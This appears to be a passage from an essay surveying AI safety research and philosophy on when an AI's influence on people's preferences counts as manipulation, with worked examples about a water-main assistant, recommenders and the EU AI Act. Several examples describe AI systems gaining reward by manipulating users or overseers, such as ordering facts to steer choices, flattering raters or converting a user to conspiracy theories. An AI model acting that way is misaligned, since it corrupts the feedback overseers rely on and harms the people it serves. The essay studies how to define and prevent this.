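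The example depends on the prosecutor committing to a method and to reporting what it finds. This commitment is valuable to the prosecutor here, and *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) discusses when it is valuable to persuaders in general. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) shows that a persuader can produce the same beliefs by collecting several results and revealing only the most favourable. For instance, the prosecutor could run two tests that always incriminate the guilty and each incriminate an innocent defendant 24% of the time. The chance that at least one test incriminates an innocent defendant is 1 − 0.76², or about 3/7, so showing the judge only the more incriminating result has the same effect as the original investigation.

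This works as described if the judge knows that there were two tests. If she thinks there was only one, an incriminating result raises her belief to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.24), or 64%, and her average belief becomes 0.6 × 64%, or 38%. Comparing that average with the 30% she started with now reveals a problem. The people who mistook a sycophantic assistant's chosen examples for random ones were in this position. The comparison can therefore detect selection that the listener doesn't know about, but not selection that she understands and allows for. Whether the second kind is manipulation depends on the definition of manipulation.

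### When asking produces the answer

The defendant in the judge's case is guilty or innocent before anyone investigates, but when a preference is constructed, the variable the assistant is supposed to learn has no value until someone asks the question.

The assistant's learning process doesn't meet the definition of uninfluenceable. Suppose each overseer always gives the same answer to the same page, and the assistant takes the first answer as final. If 70% choose replacement under frame 1 and 40% under frame 2, at least 30% would answer "replace" under frame 1 and "repair" under frame 2. After frame 1 and the answer "replace", the assistant is certain that the right reward function is R_A. This can be correct only if R_A is right for everyone who might have given that answer, including that 30%. After frame 2 and the answer "repair", the same reasoning makes R_B right for them. R_A and R_B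 can't both be right for the same people, so the P(R | μ) that the definition requires doesn't exist. Armstrong and colleagues use this argument for the child whose parents disagree.

They also prove that every unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one, provided the set of possible environments is large enough. This does not guarantee a true reward behind the answers, because the uninfluenceable process can use reward functions that describe no one's view. In their construction for the parents who answer independently, the "true" reward function when both say banker is 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D, which counts success as a doctor against the child, though neither parent suggested that. Like Huttegger's artificial propositions, this function makes the averages match.

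It is still a fact that this overseer says "replace" to one page and "repair" to the other, and an assistant could learn this pair of answers without influencing it. But to get a reward function from the pair, someone has to add a rule, such as trusting the page that begins with the road or giving each page equal weight. That rule isn't a fact about the overseer that the assistant could discover.

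In the discussion below *Reward function learning*, the post's author says that when an AI asks people about their preferences, the AI learns something, the people learn something about themselves, and they form preferences they didn't have before. The author thinks that nobody can cleanly separate these effects, and that the last is essential because human preferences are so incomplete. A commenter suggests building an AI that assumes no series of questions can change its estimate on average. The AI would then have no incentive to choose questions that steer the answers. But the assumption is false for an overseer whose answer depends on the page the AI shows them, and the AI would treat an answer its page had produced as evidence of what the overseer already wanted.

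Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to tamper without assuming a true preference. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is vulnerable to deliberate influence and hard to specify a reward for, and they accept that there may be no proper ranking of its possible values. The agent calculates the reward for each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under a default action, so it gets no credit for reward gained by changing that part.

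For the water main, the delicate part is the overseer's preference between the plans. The assistant's expected score is 7.2 points if the default is to show frame 1 and 8.4 if the default is frame 2, whichever page it actually shows, so it gains nothing by choosing one page over the other. The developer still has to choose the default page.

The method also allows the assistant to influence the overseer by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore assume that the delicate part is stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, and they say that proving this is an open problem. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable. The assumption looks weaker for a trade-off someone is making for the first time, since the last two digits of a social security number changed what students would pay for a keyboard.

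## Baselines from counterfactual or idealised preferences

Someone still has to choose the default page, so some researchers have looked for a less arbitrary comparison in two of the candidate baselines, the preferences people would have without the AI and those they would have after ideal reflection.

### Influence compared with doing nothing

Most training methods represent a person's preferences with a single, fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each "cognitive state" θ the person might be in. A cognitive state includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, since all of these affect how someone evaluates what an AI does. Each of the AI's actions can change both the outside world and θ. Carroll and colleagues call this model a dynamic-reward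 Markov decision process.

To say that an AI influenced someone, they argue, one has to say what the comparison is. Theirs is an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing at every step. If the person passes through the states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, an AI that follows the policy π influences the person when

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

Because the definition compares probabilities, an AI influences someone even if it only makes a change of mind slightly more likely.

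In their main example, an AI can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially dislikes this material and values each showing at −100. The first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each showing at +100, and he remains one as long as the showings continue. If doing nothing counts as 0, the AI's total score depends on whether Bob's original or changed values are used to judge it.

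| Number of showings | Bob as he is at each step | Bob as he was at the start | Bob as he is at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 | +100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | +200 |
| 3 | +100 | −300 | +300 |
| n | 100(n − 2) | −100n | +100n |

An AI that adds up Bob's reactions as they happen has a total of −100 after the first showing, zero after the second and a positive total from the third onward. It will therefore convert Bob if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions who can't return to the first after leaving it. If the AI can get more reward per step after the change than it ever could before, its best policy over a long enough period is to cause the change.

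An AI that planned only one or two steps ahead would have no such reason to convert Bob, but it might still show people clickbait. A misleading headline gets a good reaction immediately and loses the user's trust later, so only an AI that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it. YouTube explored longer planning periods partly because of this.

If only Bob's final preferences are used to judge the outcome, the system benefits from influencing him from the first time it shows him something. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for language models can be seen as close to this case, because raters judge an answer after reading it. By then, the answer may already have persuaded them through flattery or by leaving out an awkward fact.

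The definition doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose a man dreads piano lessons, gives the first one a value of −100, and then enjoys every lesson for as long as they continue. If an AI talks him into lessons, the numbers are exactly those in the table, yet many people would call this encouragement. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not show which of the person's evaluations should count.

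### Which evaluations should count

They compare eight objectives that a developer could give an AI whose user's preferences may change.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The AI gains by making the person easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | The AI can ignore every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The AI may hold the person to views they would have outgrown |
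| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step under inaction | The AI can't help the person improve on that course, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not change how their reward function develops | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person at the next step only | The AI can still use clickbait, and it can do less |
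| Privileged reward | One reward function that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could come to have | Often only inaction is allowed |

An AI that consults only a person's initial preferences can still have reason to change them, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it would not make him happy. His assistant can give him the motivation he lacks, but once he lives as a poet, he will dislike it. By Derek's initial preferences, the assistant should keep encouraging him, even though this changes his preferences and leaves him miserable by the standard of his new ones. The same can happen when an AI optimises a privileged reward function, even if that function is the right one.

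The last objective in the table depends on a property that Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. If EU_θ(π) is the expected total value of policy π as judged from state θ, the policy has this property when

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every state θ that the person could reach

Every version of the person must therefore consider the policy at least as good as not having the AI. Among the policies that pass this test, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. This resembles the unambiguous choice relation, with cognitive states in place of frames. In Bob's case, the AI can only do nothing, because the original Bob objects to every showing.

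The result is less extreme for the four water main plans. Suppose that without the assistant, the overseer's department would patch the pipe. The overseer who reads about the road first prefers a patch to replacement, so replacement fails. Relining and repair pass. The overseer prefers relining to repair after any of the three honest presentations, so ParetoUD selects relining. If the department would have relined the pipe anyway, no other plan passes. The test therefore protects whatever would have happened without the AI, whether or not anyone has a good reason for it.

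The test also counts versions of the person that only a lie could produce. An overseer who falsely believed that the lining would poison the water would rank relining last, below a patch. If the assistant can tell this lie, that overseer is reachable and relining fails the test, even if the assistant never tells it. A developer could avoid this by judging every plan from correct beliefs. Carroll and colleagues mention this option, but add that separating beliefs from preferences itself involves value judgments.

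Another approach is to average a person's evaluations instead of giving each one a veto. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed in 2019 that someone whose choice will change their values should maximise a weighted average of what their present and future selves want. Goldstein, in *Aggregating Utilities for Corrigible AI [Feedback Draft]*, applies this to an AI whose goals people may want to change. In the example, the AI values each paperclip at 1. It can keep this goal and make 1,000 paperclips, or accept a new goal that values each staple at 10 and end up with 500 paperclips and 500 staples. The second outcome is worth 500 under the old goal and 5,000 under the new one. With equal weights the average is 2,750, which is more than the 1,000 from keeping the old goal, so the AI accepts the change. It would refuse if the old goal had more than eight ninths of the weight.

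For Bob, equal weights produce a tie, since −100n and +100n average to 0, the same as doing nothing. If the weights are unequal, Bob is converted when his new preferences have more weight and protected when his original ones do. Goldstein also points out that averaging gives an AI a reason to seek goals that are easy to score well on, even if it has to manipulate the people who set them. Pettigrew responds to this kind of problem by giving less weight to future selves whose values are far from the present ones. The result then depends mostly on the preferences the person started with, which is close to using earlier preferences as the baseline.

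### A random recommender as the natural course

To use inaction as a baseline, a developer has to estimate what people would want without the AI. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tried this with simulated users of a content recommender. Ideally, the researchers wanted to know how users' tastes would develop if users could take in all existing content and had full control over the process. Nobody can collect such data, so they used a recommender that picks items at random and called the resulting changes "natural preference shifts".

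The researchers represented tastes as directions on a circle, and most users started near 130 degrees. Users whose tastes moved towards certain other directions made more predictable choices, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving them there. One system optimised for long-term engagement, and a short-sighted one optimised only for the next choice. The researchers then trained penalised versions of both, which gave equal weight to three scores: how well the chosen items suited users' current tastes, their initial tastes, and the tastes they would have developed with the random recommender. If a system turns someone who likes cooking into a football fan, football clips do well on the first score and may do badly on the other two.

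| Items judged by | Short-sighted | Long-term | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current tastes (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Tastes under the random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term system had the highest engagement, but its users ended up choosing things they would not have enjoyed at the start. The penalty largely corrected this. Carroll and colleagues describe the drop in engagement as slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, and a company that depends on engagement might disagree.

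The table relies on the users' true tastes, which the researchers knew because they had written the simulation. A company would have to infer them from clicks, so the researchers also trained a model to do this. The model estimated that the unpenalised long-term system scored 1.28 for initial tastes and 2.05 for tastes under the random recommender, while the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. The model still ranked the penalised system above the unpenalised one, but a company that trusted the estimates would have underestimated how much the unpenalised system had changed its users' tastes.

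Real users may not behave like the simulated ones. The researchers based the simulated users on an economic theory in which people adopt more convenient preferences, and they set up the simulation so that a long-term system would benefit from changing users' tastes. They also had to assume a rule for how tastes lead to choices, although their estimates held up fairly well when the rule was slightly wrong. Most importantly for constructed preferences, they acknowledge that the approach assumes "that there is such a thing as fixed preferences". Every simulated user has a definite taste at every moment, even when there is nothing to choose from.

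Users' tastes also drifted under the random recommender, roughly opposite to the way the other systems pushed them. What a random recommender shows also depends on the catalogue. If nine tenths of the available clips are about football, it will mostly show football. A developer who treats the outcome as a natural baseline is therefore adopting the preferences of whoever filled the catalogue.

### What counts as doing nothing

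Farquhar and colleagues design agents that get no credit for changing the delicate parts of the world. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. Their agent calculates its reward as if the person would stay on the path whatever the agent did, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way.

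But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will take the short way. When the researchers made the agent act at random a tenth of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident and then used the clear path. Similarly, an assistant built this way would not try to change an overseer's preference, but it would take advantage of a change it caused by accident. Farquhar and colleagues often want this flexibility, because an agent should respond to the world as it is. Whether it is acceptable depends on how often accidents happen and whom they help.

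The example works because the person is already standing somewhere before the agent arrives. For a preference, the developer has to estimate what would have happened without the agent's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a trusted default policy, assuming a rule for how the preference tends to change, or freezing it at its present value. All three require more than observing the person. Even an experiment can't measure the effect the method needs without further assumptions, except over a single step, because the calculation combines what the assistant did in one course of events with what the overseer would have preferred in another, and nobody can observe both.

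They tested all three on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. Each slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy. But a recommender that chose at random also changed tastes, so an AI can influence people without any incentive to do so.

Developers also have to decide when the inaction begins. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post about preventing AI systems from causing unintended damage, compares three baselines: the world as it was at the start, as it would be if the agent had never acted, and as it would be if the agent had done nothing at the latest step. In one test, the agent has to take a vase off a conveyor belt. Under some penalties that use the second baseline, the agent rescues the vase and then puts it back. The other two baselines don't give it this incentive.

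An assistant could undo useful advice in the same way. Suppose it tells the overseer on Monday that the supplier no longer makes a part needed for the repair, and the overseer now prefers replacement. If the developer penalises every difference from a world in which the assistant never spoke, the assistant has a reason on Tuesday to talk the overseer back into repair. Restarting the comparison each day removes this reason. But if the assistant had lied on Monday, the effects of the lie would become part of Tuesday's baseline. The assistant would then gain nothing by correcting the lie, and the penalty might discourage it from doing so.

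Silence can also influence people. If the overseer relies on the assistant to report corrosion, they will take its silence to mean that the pipe is sound. A world in which the assistant is silent for one day therefore differs from one in which nobody ever installed it, because without the assistant the overseer would have ordered a survey.

In 2024 Max Harms, who works on AI systems that accept correction, proposed that designers penalise an AI for any change in people's values compared with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He offered this rule as a stopgap because he did not know how to define the difference between manipulation and good advice, and he accepted that it would discourage an AI even from discussing the history of philosophy. Byrnes, who doubts that manipulation can be defined precisely enough to build the definition into an AI, objects in *Empowerment,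 corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that the rule is worse than Harms admits, because straightforward true facts can also change what a person wants.

Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. An AI that follows his rule could tell him that a shop is closed, because this changes only his plan to go there. It should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then accepted that he might have overstated the objection.

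The distinction works well for the missing repair part, which changes the overseer's plan but not their values. It is less helpful when the assistant mentions that the closed road is the only way to reach a care home. This might show the overseer how the closure affects people they already care about, or it might make them care more about road closures in general. If the overseer has never weighed a closed road against a longer-lasting pipe, there is no settled weight for the assistant to preserve. A comparison with inaction would require specifying which weight the overseer would otherwise have formed, and when.

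The rule also leaves everyone else's influence in place. If the assistant did nothing and a contractor's advertising would have made the overseer value short closures above everything else, the rule takes those values as its baseline. It would therefore penalise an assistant that helped the overseer reconsider them.

### What a person would conclude after long reflection

A reflection baseline would not tie the overseer's preferences to the contractor's advertising. In the version Byrnes describes, an imagined copy of the person has unlimited time to think in good circumstances. The AI advises the person if it pushes them towards the copy's conclusions and manipulates them if it pushes them away. Unlike the inaction baseline, this allows an AI to change someone's values for the better. Xing's Δ applies the same idea to a single comparison.

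The best-known proposal of this kind in AI safety is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", from 2004. As Carroll and colleagues explain, an AI would aim at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had developed together for longer, and were closer to the people they wish to be. Yudkowsky meant the preferences of humanity as a whole, but the idea can also apply to one person. Philosophers had proposed a similar standard much earlier. Roderick Firth, writing in 1952, held that the right evaluation is the one that an ideal observer who knows and perceives everything would make. Richard Brandt's more modest version requires only that the observer be informed, imaginative, impartial, calm and otherwise normal.

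Nobody can collect ratings from such an observer. Carroll and colleagues doubt that people can ever reach the necessary states, so an AI would have to predict the observer's conclusions from ordinary people's judgments. Those judgments include the biases that reflection was supposed to remove. A developer could still use the standard where the prediction is easy, as with the false report about corrosion.

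It is harder to predict the outcome when reflection itself changes what a person values. Byrnes asks whether reflection has a definite result, whether someone would go mad if they really had unlimited time, and what share of people would end up with true beliefs. In the discussion below the post, a commenter imagines an AI that can give someone experiences which change how much they care about cats compared with dogs. Earlier experiences have more effect than later ones. Suppose the first moves the person by 1/2, the next by 1/4, then 1/8 and so on, and that three of the six available experiences favour cats and three favour dogs. If the cats come first, the person ends up at

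1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 − 1/16 − 1/32 − 1/64 ≈ +0.77

If the dogs come first, the same experiences lead to −0.77. Both versions of the person have considered everything, yet they disagree, and each could think the AI advised them well.

The commenter describes a proposal that avoids choosing one order. The AI would consider the future selves that could result from each of its possible actions, and act only if these selves, taken together, approved. In the example with cats and dogs, the possible selves would be spread evenly around the person's present view, so most ways of combining them would leave that view unchanged. The result would differ if a single powerful experience favoured cats and none favoured dogs. If the AI gave equal weight to futures with and without this experience, the person's view should move halfway. If the AI considered the experience too strange to deserve equal weight, the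 view should move less. The commenter accepts that choosing these weights is difficult.

Another commenter suggests letting a person's values decide which paths of reflection are legitimate, while the legitimate paths help determine the values, until the two agree. This might work for someone who already has firm views on how to make up their mind. But more than one combination of values and approved paths could be mutually supporting. For example, a religious community and a secular one may each approve of the education that produces its own members.

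Defining "good conditions" raises the same problem. The overseer could spend two weeks on the water main decision working through repair costs and failure rates in a quiet office, or spend them with shopkeepers on the road that would close. Either way, the overseer is calm, knows all the facts about both plans, and has used the time to imagine one of the consequences vividly. They might favour replacement in the first case and repair in the second. A developer who defines good conditions as quiet study has therefore favoured one conclusion, perhaps without realising it, and an assistant that plans the two weeks could do so on purpose.

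Reflection provides a real baseline when people reach the same conclusion by many routes. Most factual questions are probably like this, and some value questions may be. People in Hoeffler and Ariely's experiments developed stable preferences, but this doesn't show that different routes lead to the same answer.

### No neutral way to ask

The objection that preferences are constructed at elicitation applies to all these baselines, because each assumes that the imagined person already has a preference to compare with. Carroll and colleagues informally define someone's reward function as what the best available learning technique outputs when developers use it to learn how that person would currently evaluate the AI's actions. Such a technique has to ask the person something or watch them choose. So even the reward function under inaction is a product of elicitation, and another technique might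 have produced a different one.

If the assistant does nothing and nobody else asks, the overseer gives no feedback. In the case of the leaking pipe, the overseer has made no unspoken choice between repair and replacement that a developer could recover. To get an answer, someone has to describe the plans and ask, and that description, like the engineer's report, has to present something first.

Suppose the water company writes three questions that seem neutral to its staff. When the question begins with how long each pipe will last, 70% of overseers choose replacement. That share is 50% when the question puts all the figures in a table and 40% when it begins with the road closure. The obvious baseline is the average, about 53%, but it depends on which questions the company includes and how it weights them.

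| How the company counts the questions | Calculation | Support for replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Each question once | (70 + 50 + 40) / 3 | 53% |
| With a reworded road question that also gets 40% | (70 + 50 + 40 + 40) / 4 | 50% |
| By how often engineers use each, if 60% begin with the road and 20% use each of the others | 0.2 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.6 × 40 | 48% |
| Half the weight on the life of the pipe and a quarter on each of the others | 0.5 × 70 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 40 | 57.5% |

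If 50% of overseers choose replacement after reading the assistant's own page, the page has lowered support by about three points, left it unchanged, raised it by two or lowered it by more than seven, depending on the row. The rows use the same data on how overseers answer each question but rest on different views of which questions should represent them, so no further survey of overseers will settle which row is right.

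Choosing the question at random does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to write the list and set the odds. If a coin decides whether overseers read about the pipe or the road first, average support is 55%. The coin usefully prevents anyone from picking the order to suit a particular overseer. But 55% is no closer than 53% to what overseers thought beforehand, just as the random recommender did not show what its users would have liked without it.

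Some conclusions hold whatever weights are used. Any weighted average of 70%, 50% and 40% lies between 40% and 70%. If only 15% of overseers choose replacement after the assistant falsely reports that the pipe has no corrosion, the report has lowered support relative to every possible average. If 45% choose it after reading a truthful page, that result is within the range, so these figures alone can't establish whether the page raised or lowered support.

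Even the verdict on the lie depends on which questions the company counts as neutral. A question that described six weeks of closed shops and delayed ambulances in detail, but covered how long the new pipe would last in half a line, might also bring support down to 15%. If the company counted that question as neutral, the range would widen to include the effect of the false report. Most people would refuse to count it because it gives one side far more attention than the other. They can make this judgment about how the question treats the overseer without knowing what the overseer would have preferred.

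## Definitions of manipulation by its means, its aim or the understanding it leaves

Many philosophers define manipulation by the means someone uses, what they are trying to achieve or what the other person understands afterwards. If one of these definitions works, identifying manipulation doesn't require knowing what feedback the overseer would have given without the assistant.

It is hard to define manipulation without any baseline. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes it as a way of getting people to do what they were "not initially inclined to do". An overseer who has never compared a closed road with a longer-lasting pipe had no initial inclination towards either plan. This part of the description therefore fits honest advice as well as a lie, and something else has to distinguish them.

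### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. It counts an influence as covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it.

Susser and colleagues illustrate the idea elsewhere with someone who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Some friends openly tempt this person with a glass, and the person can resist or knowingly give in. Other friends secretly arrange to post articles about the calories in alcohol, expecting the person to see them and stay sober. Susser and colleagues count only the secret plan as manipulation, because the person couldn't take its influence into account, even though it leads to a decision the person approves of.

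Many familiar kinds of manipulation are not hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), which Noggle revised in 2026, mentions a teenager who nags for a new phone and friends who press someone to smoke. Susser and colleagues would reply that these people either leave their target no acceptable choice, which is coercion, or influence the target with bad reasons that the target can see. This reply keeps their definition consistent but departs from how most people use the word "manipulation".

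It is also unclear what must be in the open. Cass Sunstein has asked whether a government that prints graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that smokers can roughly guess why the pictures are there, and that a hidden influence undermines reliable assumptions like this one. Their view is close to that of Everitt and colleagues, who hold that tampering breaks the conditions under which feedback was supposed to be informative. An overseer can see which fact comes first on a page and will normally assume that the assistant chose the order for clarity. If the assistant chose it to get short jobs, it has hidden its aim from the overseer.

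*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that warns users about manipulative tactics, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. But it tests whether the warnings help by measuring how far users' beliefs shift. This measure needs a baseline, the user's earlier belief, which the definition does not. Truthful information, such as a report that a part is missing, would also shift beliefs.

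### Bypassing reason, trickery and pressure

Other philosophers hold that manipulation bypasses reasoning. Taken literally, this definition covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising as people commonly imagine them. It excludes the ten ordinary tactics listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such as guilt trips and exaggerating an option's advantages, because none of them bypasses the target's reasoning altogether. If bypassing reasoning means any influence other than rational argument, the definition covers too much. It then includes dressing up for an interview and showing a driver a film about a crash caused by texting at the wheel, which may tell the driver nothing new, though neither is obviously manipulative.

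Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery. On his account, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters for the choice. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. The false report about corrosion fits this account well. Applying the account to the order of the facts requires knowing how much attention a closed road deserves compared with forty more years of service. But the overseer was trying to make that same trade-off, so the standard for attention is itself an ideal preference.

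Claudia Mills avoids this by using the manipulator's own standard. In her view, a manipulator offers reasons they know to be bad as though they were good. On this definition, an assistant manipulates the overseer if it stresses the road more than it believes the road deserves. A model that has only learned which order gets higher ratings may have no belief about how much stress the road deserves.

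Some manipulation doesn't involve trickery. A doctor may let a patient see that she will be upset if the patient refuses a drug, and the patient may take it to keep the peace. Noggle's more recent theory (2025) covers both trickery and pressure by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. Under pressure, the mistake is to act against one's own better judgment, as when a parent who has decided against a new phone gives in to nagging. People can make this mistake only if they already have a judgment on the matter. An assistant that reopens the question every hour until the overseer picks repair has put pressure on them, but an overseer with no settled view hasn't acted against their better judgment by giving in.

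Michael Klenk's definition suits AI systems better because it requires carelessness instead of a plan to mislead. On his account, a manipulator influences people without caring whether the method shows them reasons to do what the manipulator wants. Suppose a website automatically tries out layouts and notifications and keeps whatever makes people stay longest. Nobody set out to mislead the users, but the process includes no check on whether the changes give them a reason to stay. Training an assistant on overseers' ratings is careless in the same way, unless another part of the training rewards giving good reasons.

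### What the influencer is trying to achieve

A surgeon can tell a patient that 90% of people survive an operation or that 10% die. If she gives both figures, one still has to come first, just as the assistant has to begin with the pipe or the road. Some defenders of nudges, which are subtle changes in how people encounter a choice, argue that choosing the order deliberately isn't manipulative because some order is unavoidable. The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy responds with the example of a crowded subway train. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't entitle a man on his way to a job interview to bump a rival out of the door just before it closes.

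The analogy helps explain why the same order seems worse when training favoured it because it led to short jobs than when a coin flip chose it, even though only the reason for the choice differs.

Carroll and colleagues divide this idea into properties that researchers might look for in a machine. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) examines four:

- *Incentive*: influencing the person would help the system do better at what it was trained for.
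- *Intent*: the system behaves as though it reasons or plans about how the influence serves some objective, whether or not it thinks as a human does.
- *Covertness*: the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change them.
- *Harm*: the influence leaves the person worse off.

The assistant's expected score was 8.4 points if it began with the road and 7.2 if it began with the life of the pipe, so it has an incentive to begin with the road. It might never have discovered this, and it might also begin with the road by chance. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) explains that intent separates such accidents from a systematic pattern. If the assistant switches to the other order as soon as that order produces more repairs, it behaves as though it plans.

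Covertness is a less reliable sign of manipulation. More covert influence is on average more manipulative, according to *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, but relying on covertness as a sign can sometimes mislead. For example, a pupil often doesn't know why a maths tutor sets problems in a certain order, and might learn less if the tutor stopped to explain.

One can check for incentives, intent and covertness without knowing what the overseer would otherwise have chosen. Checking for harm does require a baseline, because anyone who claims the overseer is worse off after reading the page has to specify what they are comparing against and whose preferences they are using.

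Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to infer an AI's aim from its results. In *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, he suggests that an AI learns people's preferences honestly if the preferences people end up with don't depend sensitively on the AI's initial values.

The water main assistant fails this test. It gets 6 points for carrying out a replacement the overseer wants and 10 for a repair the overseer wants, so it begins with the road, and 40% of overseers choose replacement. Suppose the developer raises the reward for a wanted replacement to 20. The assistant's expected scores are now:

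Pipe first: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17

Road first: 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 10 = 14

The assistant switches to the other page, and 70% of overseers choose replacement. If the assistant could not influence them, the new reward would have made no difference, because the assistant carries out whichever plan they choose. The test compares two possible assistants, so it doesn't need an uninfluenced overseer. But Armstrong found that the test fails if an AI turns people into yes-men. An overseer who approves everything suits an assistant with almost any rewards, so the result no longer depends on what the assistant values.

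A stricter proposal is that an AI should supply relevant information and have no stake in what the person ends up wanting. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes thinks this matches ordinary intuitions well, but he rejects it because nobody can explain something difficult without caring what the listener concludes. Suppose the overseer reads that one joint is corroded and thinks the whole pipe is. A good explainer notices this, works out where the misunderstanding came from and draws a clearer diagram. The explainer is then trying to change the overseer's beliefs, and those beliefs affect which plan the overseer wants. Byrnes hopes advanced AI will explain new and unintuitive ideas to people, and an indifferent system would do this badly.

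A commenter on his post suggests permitting this aim within limits. The AI could try to make people understand a question they asked about, without planning for what they would do with the answer. If it expected a bad decision, it could leave a note with its reasons instead of slanting the discussion. The commenter accepts that this would make some explanations worse. Under this rule, the assistant could aim for a correct reading of the survey but not for a repair. It would still have to put one fact first, but it could not choose which one based on its effect on the decision.

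### Changes that people direct themselves

A rule against influencing what people want could also stop them from changing their minds. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, Ammann argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. She uses "legitimate" much as political philosophers do when discussing institutions, to assess how a result came about rather than whether it is good.

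In Ammann's examples, three people come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he goes to concerts and listens closely for weeks until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques on its members. A recommender system shows Finley one jazz video after another until Finley is obsessed. Ammann asks how far each person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Daniel could have stopped at any time, while the cult's methods left Elsa much less able to. Finley's case falls between the two. Nobody forced the videos on Finley, but Finley didn't seek them out either, and such systems can encourage compulsive viewing.

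None of these verdicts depends on what music the three would otherwise have liked. By the same standard, the overseer has some control if they can ask for the facts in another order, talk to a colleague or take another week. An assistant that chooses the order of the facts to get repairs leaves these options open, but the overseer doesn't know there is any reason to use them.

One commenter objects that some acceptable changes don't allow second thoughts, and compares them to crossing a hanging bridge on which it is dangerous to stop. Ammann accepts that her criterion would rule out some changes people might welcome, such as pressing a button that makes everyone peaceful, but she thinks abandoning the criterion would risk much worse outcomes.

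Her warning about blocking legitimate change draws on what the philosopher Nguyen calls value collapse. When people express a value as a number, they pay attention to what the number captures and may stop noticing the rest. A school that judges pupils by their grade averages can lose sight of curiosity. Ammann expects AI to make this worse. A manager who reads job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise that the firm needs something it had never listed. A system that scores applications by the existing criteria will pass over such candidates more consistently than a person would.

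A reward model also records criteria from one moment. If a developer trained one on overseers' first reactions to road closures and then penalised the assistant for every later change in those reactions, the overseers might be stuck with a trade-off they had made up on the spot. Protecting people's earlier preferences is therefore not always cautious, especially when they had only just formed them.

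### The legal definition in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. As the law firm DLA Piper (2025) breaks it down, Article 5(1)(a) applies to an AI system that:

1. uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques,
2. with the objective or effect of "materially distorting" people's behaviour,
3. by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and causing them to make one they would not otherwise have made,
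4. in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The European Commission adopted guidelines on this and other bans two days later. They aren't binding, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes. Another law firm's summary, Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*, relates this ban to covert influence and people's "cognitive autonomy". Because the article uses the word "manipulative" to say what it forbids, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposed, before the final text, to explain the term by incentives, intent and covertness.

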